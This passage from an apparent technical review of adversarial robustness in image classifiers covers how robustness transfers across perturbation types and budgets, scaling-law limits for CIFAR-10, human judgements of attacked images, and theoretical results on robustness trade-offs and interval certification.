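The largest of these experiments tests which design choices help robustness carry over. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) takes 40 existing networks pretrained on large image collections and fine-tunes each on six small datasets of everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images. It uses two training losses (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES) and three fine-tuning procedures, for a total of 1,440 combinations. All the adversarial training uses L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255.

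The study uses 23 kinds of test perturbation. Twelve are the four AutoAttack attacks under each of three norms, and the other eleven are common corruptions, which are accidental damage such as noise, blur, snow, changes in brightness and contrast, and JPEG compression. The analysis groups the results into five types: clean images, L∞, L2, L1 and common corruptions. Only the last three types measure transfer, because L∞ at 4/255 is also the attack used in training.

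The best combination overall was ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, with ordinary pre-training on a large version of ImageNet and full fine-tuning for 50 passes with TRADES. Its accuracies over the six datasets and five types average 66% (a total of 19.79 out of a possible 30). On the object and satellite datasets, the best networks scored above 80% on all five types.

| Size of network | Best network | Average accuracy |
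|---|---|---|
| 80–90 million parameters | ConvNeXt-Base | 66% |
| 25–30 million | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 55% |
| 5–10 million | CoaT-Tiny, part convolution and part attention | 53% |

The amount of fine-tuning mattered even more than size. The best network averaged about 41% with five passes through the data, and about 43% when fine-tuning changed only the final layer. In both of these settings, which take less compute, the top three networks had all been adversarially trained before fine-tuning. With 50 full passes, the best such network ranked only ninth. Prior adversarial training is therefore most useful when there is little compute for more of it later.

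To see whether robustness to one type of perturbation goes with robustness to another, the study ranks the 80 fully fine-tuned networks under each type and compares the rankings. The average correlation is 0.795, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It is higher among large networks (0.850) than among small ones (0.611), and it ranges from 0.681 on pets to 0.849 on cars.

These correlations are weaker evidence of transfer than they may seem. They include the rankings for clean images and for the training attack. A better starting network will also do better on every test, even if adversarial training adds no robustness outside L∞. The average uses absolute values, so a trade-off between two types of robustness would raise it. Most importantly, the comparison includes no networks with ordinary fine-tuning, so it can help someone choose a network but cannot show how much L∞ training itself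 improved accuracy under blur or L1 attacks.

The test budgets outside L∞ are also fairly small, at 2 for L2 and 75 for L1. In Kang and colleagues' experiments on full-size photographs, an L2 budget of 2 would fall between the second and third smallest of six, and 75 was the second smallest of seven L1 budgets.

### Training at one budget and testing at another

Even within one norm, an attacker may use a different budget from the one used in training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate ResNet-18 at each of five L∞ budgets and tested them all at every budget. These are their results on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack:

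| Trained at | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Robustness carries over almost completely to smaller perturbation budgets. Under attack at 4/255, the network trained at 8/255 is as accurate as the one trained at 4/255. At 1/255, it is 6.5 points less accurate than the network trained at that budget, but only because it makes more mistakes on clean images. It keeps 95% of its correct labels under the attack, compared with 93% for the network trained at 1/255.

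Robustness only partly transfers to larger budgets. Training at 4/255 gives 36.57% accuracy at 8/255, and training at 1/255 gives 20.50%. Hou and Liu describe robustness learned at one budget as generalizing poorly to others, which fits transfer to larger budgets better than transfer to smaller ones.

Their remedy is one network that takes the expected budget as an extra input. A small added module uses the budget to rescale and shift the network's internal features, and each training batch uses budgets drawn at random. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this network scored 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% at 8/255, and it beat the matched network at all four non-zero budgets. It was less successful in other settings, such as with a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, where it scored 21.82% at 8/255 and the matched network scored 39.61%.

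The network also needs the attack budget as an input, which a real attacker will not supply. Training with random budgets but without this input gave 87.59% accuracy on clean images and 39.21% at 8/255. Compared with training at 8/255 throughout, accuracy was 3.5 points higher on clean images and 3.9 points lower under the strongest attack.

### How much carries over

The first row of Hou and Liu's results shows why a transfer experiment needs an undefended network for comparison. At 1/255, the network trained at 8/255 scores 80.27% and an undefended network scores 57.86%, so adversarial training accounts for only about 22 of those percentage points. The table gives the share defined at the start for the experiments that included all three comparisons or allow them to be made.

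| Trained on | Tested on | Undefended | Trained on something else | Matched | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, MNIST | L1 10 | 12.4% | 68.0% | 78.5% | 84% |
| L1, MNIST | L2 2 | 8.5% | 50.6% | 71.8% | 67% |
| L∞, MNIST | L2 2 | 8.5% | 11.3% | 71.8% | 4% |
| L1, CIFAR-10 | L∞ 4/255 | 0.0% | 53.4% | 71.0% | 75% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | L1 7.8 | 0.0% | 16.4% | 66.2% | 25% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | L1 4 | 3.8% | 64.4% | 79.5% | 80% |
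| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 20 pixels | 0.1% | 3.8% | 56.3% | 7% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | Rotations and shifts | 5.9% | 9% | 83% | 4% |
| L∞ 8/255, CIFAR-10 | L∞ 1/255 | 57.9% | 80.3% | 86.8% | 77% |
| L∞ 1/255, CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 0.0% | 20.5% | 43.1% | 48% |

The rows come from different networks, and in the L1 test at budget 4 the architectures also differ, so only large differences between shares are meaningful. L1 training protects well against L2 perturbations and vice versa, and on CIFAR-10 L1 training also protects against L∞ perturbations. The usual L∞ training protects much less against concentrated changes, and hardly at all against rotations.

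Subtracting the undefended network's accuracy corrects for a weak attack, but the share still depends on the test budget. The two L1 tests of L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks give 80% at a budget of 4 and 25% at 7.8. Testing only at the smaller budget would suggest that L∞ training can nearly replace L1 training, even though it seems mostly unable to at the larger one. Testing over a range of budgets, as Kang and colleagues advise, therefore matters as much for measuring transfer as the choice of attacks.

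## Whether more scale would help, and what people see in attacked images

The best CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify about a quarter of test images under attack at 8/255. Much of the progress so far came from larger networks, longer training and more generated images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to more than 200 training runs to find out how much more these could help. They also found that people often could not correctly label the attacked images that still fooled their best network.

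### The training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, using the TRADES loss and ten-step PGD. The training images all came from generative models, in seven versions of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a standard network's internal features on generated and real images. The seven versions had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65, where 0 would mean that the statistics match exactly.

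The training sets held 5 million to 100 million images, and one additional run used 300 million. Training used nearly every image only once, so a larger training set always meant new images. Each image required about 27 forward passes through the network, compared with about 3 in ordinary training. Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ images this way takes about $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations.

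### The loss formula

The main formula splits the loss on attacked test images into three parts. With the fitted values filled in, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second is due to the limited number of images. The third is a floor that neither a larger network nor more images can lower. Poorer images raise the floor, and they also make the second term smaller, so there is less for additional images to remove. The loss here is the TRADES loss, and a straight line fitted to the same runs converts it to accuracy:

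$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

Their best network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images drawn from 300 million distinct ones, with some original photographs mixed in. At an FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They sum to 0.695, which converts to 73.7% accuracy under the 40-step PGD attack used for the fit. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about one point lower, or about 72.7% here. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, so the formula's prediction was about a point too low.

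The formula also did well on other tests close to the range it was fitted on. It predicted the losses for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. According to the formula, the previous record network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59%, while the larger one reached 70.69%. When the images are good, parameters and images should increase at about the same rate, according to the formula.

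### How far the 90% limit reaches beyond the data

The table shows what the fitted values imply if each computing budget is split optimally between parameters and images. The accuracies are for the PGD attack.

| Training operations | Best existing generator, FID 1.65 | Perfect generator, FID 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²² | 76% | 81% |
| 10²⁴ | 79% | 84% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

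Bartoldson and colleagues report a 90% limit, which assumes a perfect image generator. With the best generator they had, the limit is 84%. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 processors, even with unlimited perfect images. For that much computation, their formula's best network would have about 3 trillion parameters and train on about 45 trillion 32×32-pixel images.

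The runs behind the fit used between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, a range of three orders of magnitude. The estimated compute for matching people is more than nine orders of magnitude above the largest run. The fit's loss floor of 0.48 is especially uncertain because no run came near it. The largest runs had losses of about 0.73, and the line that converts loss to accuracy has to extend from there to the floor. A second formula by Bartoldson and colleagues, which better fits the runs with poor images, has a floor of 0.52, which lowers the accuracy limit on the same line from 90% to 87%.

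An earlier extrapolation soon proved too pessimistic. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the best accuracy under AutoAttack grew as the 0.01 power of computation. Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which adds about 1.4 points to their best result of 60.14%. If that trend held, reaching 73.71% would require hundreds of millions of times more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues reached that accuracy a few months later with about 35 times the computation of the earlier study's largest run.

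The difference came mostly from the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million generated images from an older model, and they noted that networks trained with generated images gained more from scale. They also could not fully reproduce the recipe they started from. Although they checked their code and settings carefully, their version of a network with a published accuracy of 63.58% reached 59.92%. Their scaling law therefore describes only this underperforming recipe.

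Bartoldson and colleagues' formula has a similar weakness because it covers only wide residual networks trained in one way. Scaling up the computation that Wu and colleagues list for their smaller vision transformer gives roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations to train the larger one, which scored 74.97%. The formula predicts about 73% under AutoAttack for that much computation, about two points lower. MeanSparse added 1.57 points to the WRN-94-16 without retraining it, and the formula would require about four times the computation for the same gain. Both results make it more likely that the 10³⁰ figure applies to one method rather than to robustness in general, though neither is large enough to show whether the limit itself would move.

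### Larger experiments on other images

On ImageNet, scale has recently helped more. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy at the usual budget of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Although it was trained only on L∞ perturbations, it also beat the best earlier L∞-trained networks by 14.2 points at an L2 budget of 2 and by 12.9 points at an L1 budget of 75. Part of the L2 and L1 gains may come from better recognition overall, because the comparison does not separate that from better transfer to other perturbation types.

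They made this run feasible by reducing the computation it needed. Most of the training used images shrunk to 112×112 pixels and a one-step attack, followed by a short phase with full-size images and a three-step attack. In a test with a smaller transformer, shrinking the images cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. An extrapolation that assumes a fixed training recipe does not account for such savings.

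More data seems to matter less for networks without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate was 3.2 points lower with ten times the data and 13.4 points lower with ten times the parameters. But larger models usually get more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points, while that of size fell only to 12.5. DINOv2 models, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, did about as well as models trained on roughly 155 times as many.

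These figures do not contradict the CIFAR-10 results, because the attacks were very different. They included geometric masks laid over the picture, colour shifts, noise and artistic renderings, and none used the model's gradients.

All these studies count only the computation used for training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that computation at test time can also improve robustness if training has prepared the model to use it. Its experiments mostly concern small models that process both images and text, so they provide little evidence about the CIFAR-10 limit.

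### When the attack really changes the picture

The floor in the formula could come from the training method or from some attacked images being impossible to classify correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 each labelled every attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also labelled the unaltered versions.

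On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images that the network had misclassified. Nobody labelled the other 7,371 attacked images, which the network had classified correctly. If people labelled all of those correctly too, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4, which got 44% of the misclassified images right, would reach 85.31%.

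Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of its four labellers, or one with high confidence, chose the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network. For instance, one image of a horse now looked convincingly like a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed any clear object.

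The "about 10%" figure is the estimated human error rate of 9.5%, while the invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. The attack did not cause all of the human errors. People were 25 points less accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, so they must have mislabelled roughly one in nine of the unaltered versions too, which would account for about 3 of the 9.5 points.

RobustBench counts the original label as correct for every attacked image, so a classifier that agreed perfectly with people would lose points on invalid images, such as a horse that the attack had turned into a dog. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. Part of the network's gain is automatic, because it had misclassified every image removed.

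Most of the gap remains, however. The network misclassifies 26.3% of the test set. Invalid images account for 7.3 points of this, and people could still recognize the images in the other 19 points.

The formula's limit of 90% is close to the human figure of 90.46%, but this is weak evidence that invalid images cause the limit. The limit depends on the formula and on perfect training images, and the human figure comes from three colleagues of the researchers. The set of invalid images is also specific to one network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues in which perturbations fooled people more easily if the attacked network was robust. As networks improve, a growing share of successful attacks may therefore change what the picture shows, and the limit may fall further.

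Other evidence also suggests that 8/255 is a large budget for CIFAR-10. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which people were poor at spotting small perturbations but much better at 8/255. People can notice a perturbation and still recognise the object, however. On ImageNet, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows an attack at 16/255, four times the usual budget, on a photograph of a bobsled. The attack erased the kerb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background.

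### Networks that ignore real changes

If an allowed perturbation can turn an image of a horse into an image of a dog, a network whose prediction stays the same under every allowed perturbation will still label the new image a horse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this an invariance-based adversarial example, in which a small change alters the true label but not the network's prediction. The paper uses "sensitivity-based" for the more familiar kind, in which the prediction changes but the true label does not.

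Handwritten digits show why a single budget cannot prevent both errors. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, so the change can have an L∞ size of 1, yet the digit is the same. With a budget of only 0.4, an attacker can close the top of a four with a grey stroke and fade the other strokes to a similar grey, and the result may read as a nine. A budget large enough to include the shift therefore also requires the network to ignore the changes to the four, while a budget small enough to exclude those changes does not require the network to classify the shifted digit correctly. A single budget could prevent both errors only if every harmless change were smaller in the chosen norm than every change of meaning, which is not true of any of the usual norms.

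Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered MNIST images to change the digit a person would see, some with an automatic procedure and some by hand. They kept the changes within an L∞ budget of 0.4, at which the network they tested had a certified accuracy of 87%. The network provably kept its original label on the altered images. When forty people labelled these images, the network agreed with them on 63% of those altered automatically and only 12% of those altered by hand.

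The proof correctly established in every case that the label would not change, but for most of the hand-made images the label should have changed. Certified accuracy doesn't measure this kind of error, because it counts a constant label as a success over the whole allowed set. At this budget, higher certified accuracy can therefore mean that a network ignores more of what people use to tell digits apart.

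This criticism applies most strongly to large budgets. On MNIST, a budget of 0.4 lets an attacker change every pixel by most of the distance between black and mid-grey. A certificate at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 covers changes that people can hardly see, which are much less likely to alter what the image shows.

### Whether robust networks categorize as people do

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adversarially trained networks draw the boundaries between classes where people do. If they did, their resistance to small perturbations would be a sign of something more general. The paper used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two convolutional networks and two transformers, with robust accuracies at 4/255 ranging from 42.2% to 62.3%.

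The experiment used images on which two of the networks disagreed sharply. For each pair of networks and each pair of classes, such as lion and race car, a search procedure adjusted the inputs to an image generator until one network confidently classified the image as a lion and the other confidently classified it as a race car. Using a generator instead of changing pixels directly kept the images looking like objects. The eight classes allow 56 ordered pairs, so six pairs of networks and three images per combination gave 1,008 images. Sixty participants each judged 168 images by choosing between the two classes, which gave ten judgements per image.

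On images made to target a particular network, that network's choices matched people's 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice about 50% of the time.

The study's design explains part of this result. The two networks behind each image always give opposite answers, so every human choice matches exactly one of them, and the four networks' scores have to average about 50%. One network could still have scored well above the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one of the networks, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. With real participants, none of the four was much closer to people's judgements than the others.

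The more informative comparison is with 17 other robust networks from RobustBench, which were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, with network averages ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with participants, although a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 17.

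The study included no undefended networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training makes a network agree with people more or less. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people mostly sided with the robust network when it disagreed with an undefended one. Adversarial training may well help, but still leave a considerable gap between networks and people. The images also lie far outside the small neighbourhoods around photographs in which networks are trained to keep the label constant, so the disagreement does not contradict their measured robustness.

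### What only people can decide

Attacks and certificates both rely on the assumption that the original label remains correct throughout the allowed set. This depends on what people see, so stronger attacks and tighter proofs cannot test it. Zimmerli and colleagues tested it by having six people label pictures covered by geometric masks. The people were more than 93% accurate even with the heaviest masks, so the pictures were still valid tests. The best models in that comparison misclassified about 13% of them.

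However, human judgements cannot show how accurate people would be under a worst-case attack. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) points out that the usual attacks do not work on human perception, because it varies from one trial to the next, depends on what came before and provides no gradients. The perturbations in Bartoldson and colleagues' study were designed to fool a network rather than people. Their 90.46% is therefore an estimate of how many images kept their meaning, and human accuracy could be lower under an attack aimed at people.

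## What has been proved about the limits of any defence

A low score under attack may only mean that nobody has found a good enough training method. A proof can cover every possible classifier, but it needs assumptions about the data. Most of the proofs below concern artificial data simple enough to analyse, so their relevance to photographs depends on how closely photographs resemble that data.

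### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of $d + 1$ numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

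The strong feature $x_1$ gives the right label with probability $p$. Each of the $d$ weak features has a mean of η or −η, depending on the label, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose $p$ = 0.95, $d$ = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

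An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature toward the wrong class. The weak features then have exactly the distribution of the other class, and their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem is that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

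The proof compares how often the two kinds of feature conflict with and without the attack. Let $q$ be the probability that the classifier follows the strong feature when the weak ones come from the other class, and let $r$ be the probability that it contradicts both when they agree. On clean data, a conflict means that the strong feature is wrong, which happens with probability $1 - p$. Under attack, a conflict means that the strong feature is right, which happens with probability $p$. Therefore

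$$\text{clean error} = (1-p)\,q + p\,r, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = p\,q + (1-p)\,r$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the strong feature matches the label. Since $p$ is at least 1/2, accuracy under attack is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error rate. With $p$ = 0.95, that factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this last limit.

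More training data cannot help, because the theorem holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. The theorem is one possible explanation for why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on real images, but it does not prove that this loss is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues found some signs of the same mechanism in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training used only the more strongly correlated ones. But they also found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images.

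### Whether real classes lie far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes, unlike the artificial ones, do not overlap. They measured the L∞ distance between each image and the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found after excluding a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones such as "dog" and "bird".

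| Dataset | Closest test and training image | Closest training images | Budget considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

If every two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation smaller than $r$. This classifier picks the class that contains the nearest possible image. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from any other, so the label stays the same. For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

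The artificial distribution fails this condition because Gaussian noise has no upper limit and the strong feature is sometimes wrong, so inputs from the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. MNIST also fails it at a budget of 0.4, the largest in common use. Two training images of different digits are 0.737 apart and can become the same picture within that budget, so no classifier can be robust on every training image.

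Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Their theorem undermines the argument that it must be intrinsic, but their measurements are weak evidence that a robust classifier is achievable. Almost any collection of clearly different pictures would pass the distance test, probably even if the labels were random. The classifier in the proof also needs the distance to every possible image of a class, which nobody can compute from 50,000 examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show how far apart the classes are in the underlying distribution.

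They blame the loss of accuracy on training methods that fail to generalize. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images, and under attack the gap between training and test accuracy was about 50 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the accuracy of TRADES under ten-step PGD from 48.58% to 52.32%. Clean accuracy rose only from 84.46% to 84.69%, still far below the 93.81% of an ordinary network.

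Leaderboard results support part of their case. Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have both risen considerably since 2018, so the early networks had not reached an unavoidable limit. It is still unknown whether the best current networks are close to one.

### How much data robust learning needs

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn from limited examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), using two overlapping clouds of points. Inputs with label $y$ come from a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The learner does not know the vector $\theta$, whose entries have a typical size of 1.

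They chose σ in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, so that one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robustness to L∞ perturbations of size ε, the number of examples $n$ has to satisfy

$$n \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

where $c$ is a constant. With fewer examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, no better than guessing. Simply averaging the examples, with the sign of the negative ones reversed, succeeds with about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ of them, so the bound is nearly exact. At a fixed budget, an input with four times as many values needs roughly twice as many examples.

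In the proof, the attacker removes the learner's best estimate of θ from the inputs. After $n$ examples, the entries of this estimate have a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2 + n)}$. If the largest entry is within the budget, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of the positive class and add it to inputs of the negative class. To anyone who knows only the training examples, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero. The attacker needs only one perturbation per class, and the same two perturbations work against every algorithm.

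A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. With that many dimensions, σ² = 24 and a budget of 0.9, the entries of the estimate after one training example have a typical size of 0.2, and the largest is almost always below the budget.

| What the learner knows | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One example | about 99% | at most about 51% |
| The average of 100 examples | over 99.9% | about 98% |
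| The exact value of θ | over 99.9% | about 99.9% |

But the need for more data depends on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every value is +1 or −1 and is slightly more likely than not to match the pattern of its class. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But rounding each value to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes any L∞ perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough. The model resembles MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Adding a thresholding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robustness, but thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

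Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Adding 500,000 web photographs to the CIFAR-10 training data later improved robust accuracy, which also fits their prediction.

Generated images do not count toward $n$, because the theorem covers every procedure that starts from $n$ examples, including one that trains a diffusion model on them and then generates millions more. They still raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably, even though the diffusion model that produced them was trained on the same 50,000 photographs. Those photographs must have contained more useful information than earlier training extracted. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that prior knowledge about images could get around their bound, and the design of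 a diffusion model may supply some of that knowledge.

### Why resistance to L∞ and to L1 can exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh used the data with one strong and many weak features to prove that resistance to one norm can rule out resistance to another. An attacker reverses the strong feature by changing it from +1 to −1 or back, and reverses the weak ones by shifting each of them by 2η. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, these are the budgets an attacker needs:

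| Feature to reverse | L∞ budget | L1 budget |
|---|---|---|
| The strong one | 2 | 2 |
| All the weak ones | 0.06 | 600 |

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can therefore destroy the information in the weak features but not in the strong one, while an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can do the opposite. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy under the L∞ attack and 0% under the L1 attack. A classifier that averages the weak features has about 0.1% accuracy under the L∞ attack and about 99.9% under the L1 attack.

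No other way of combining the features does better. After the L∞ attack, an input of class +1 has a strong feature that usually indicates +1 and weak features that indicate −1. An input of class −1 has exactly the same distribution after an L1 attack that reverses the strong feature. A classifier cannot tell these two cases apart, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to exactly 100%. Their average is therefore 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

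The result depends on the L∞ attacker being able to reverse the weak features completely. Tramèr and Boneh also analyse a case with $p$ = 0.977, an L∞ budget of 1.5η and an L1 budget of 3. In this case, one classifier keeps at least 65% accuracy when the attacker can choose either norm for each input. It uses only the sign of the strong feature, which limits the harm an L1 attacker can do by changing that feature. But if the attacker can use part of each budget on the same input, they can give every feature a mean of zero, and no classifier does better than guessing.

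They prove a similar conflict between L∞ perturbations and small shifts of the image, treating the features as pixels in a grid. A shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions and so hide it among the weak ones. For one choice of settings, one classifier can keep its error below 10% under L∞ attacks and another can do so under shifts, but any single classifier has an error of at least about 42.5% when averaged over the two attacks.

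Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Their experiments suggest that the conflict is only partial on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on both kinds of attack was only a few points less accurate under each than a network trained on that kind alone. Photographs must therefore contain some features that withstand both kinds of attack at the budgets they tested. Yang and colleagues measured distances only in L∞, so those distances do not show how many such features there are.

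### What interval bounds can and cannot prove

Theorems about interval bounds concern what people can certify rather than how robust a network can be. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives an encouraging result. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ, and its interval bounds over every box of inputs are within δ of the function's minimum and maximum on that box. So for any accurate and robust network, another network exists with almost identical outputs and nearly exact interval bounds.

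The proof cuts the function into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. Each network adds up bumps, which equal 1 on a box of inputs and quickly fall to 0 outside it. A clipping step then keeps the sum between 0 and 1. A slice well below the function's values on a box always contributes its full height, and a slice well above them contributes nothing. Interval analysis can therefore lose precision only in the few slices near the function's minimum and maximum on that box.

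This proves that a suitable network exists, but Baader and colleagues give no method for training one and do not establish how large it must be. Their own construction would be useless for images because it places the bumps on a grid, and even two grid positions for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would give more than 10^924 grid points. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* extends the theorem to many other activation functions.

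Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a negative result that seems to contradict this. (A 2022 version is titled *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*.) It concerns three points on a line, labelled −1 at −2, +1 at 0, and −1 at 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around each point at every radius below 1. No ReLU network allows interval bounds to prove robustness at all those radii.

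A simple family of networks shows how both theorems can hold. For any $t$ from 0 up to but not including 1, let

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{ReLU}(x - t) + \text{ReLU}(-x - t)}{1 - t}$$

The output is positive exactly when $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so every one of these networks is robust around 0 at all radii below 1. For a radius $r$ above $t$, interval analysis assumes both ReLU outputs can reach $r - t$ at once, although no single $x$ makes both positive. The resulting lower limit on $f$ is $1 - 2(r-t)/(1-t)$, which is positive only if $r$ is below $(1+t)/2$.

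| $t$ | True robust radius around 0 | Radius that intervals can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.995 |

Baader and colleagues' theorem implies that, for any target radius below 1, there is a network that interval bounds can certify at that radius. But Mirman and colleagues proved that interval bounds always fail to certify the same network at some larger radius below 1. Near the decision boundary the network's output approaches zero, so even a tiny error in the bounds is enough to prevent a proof.

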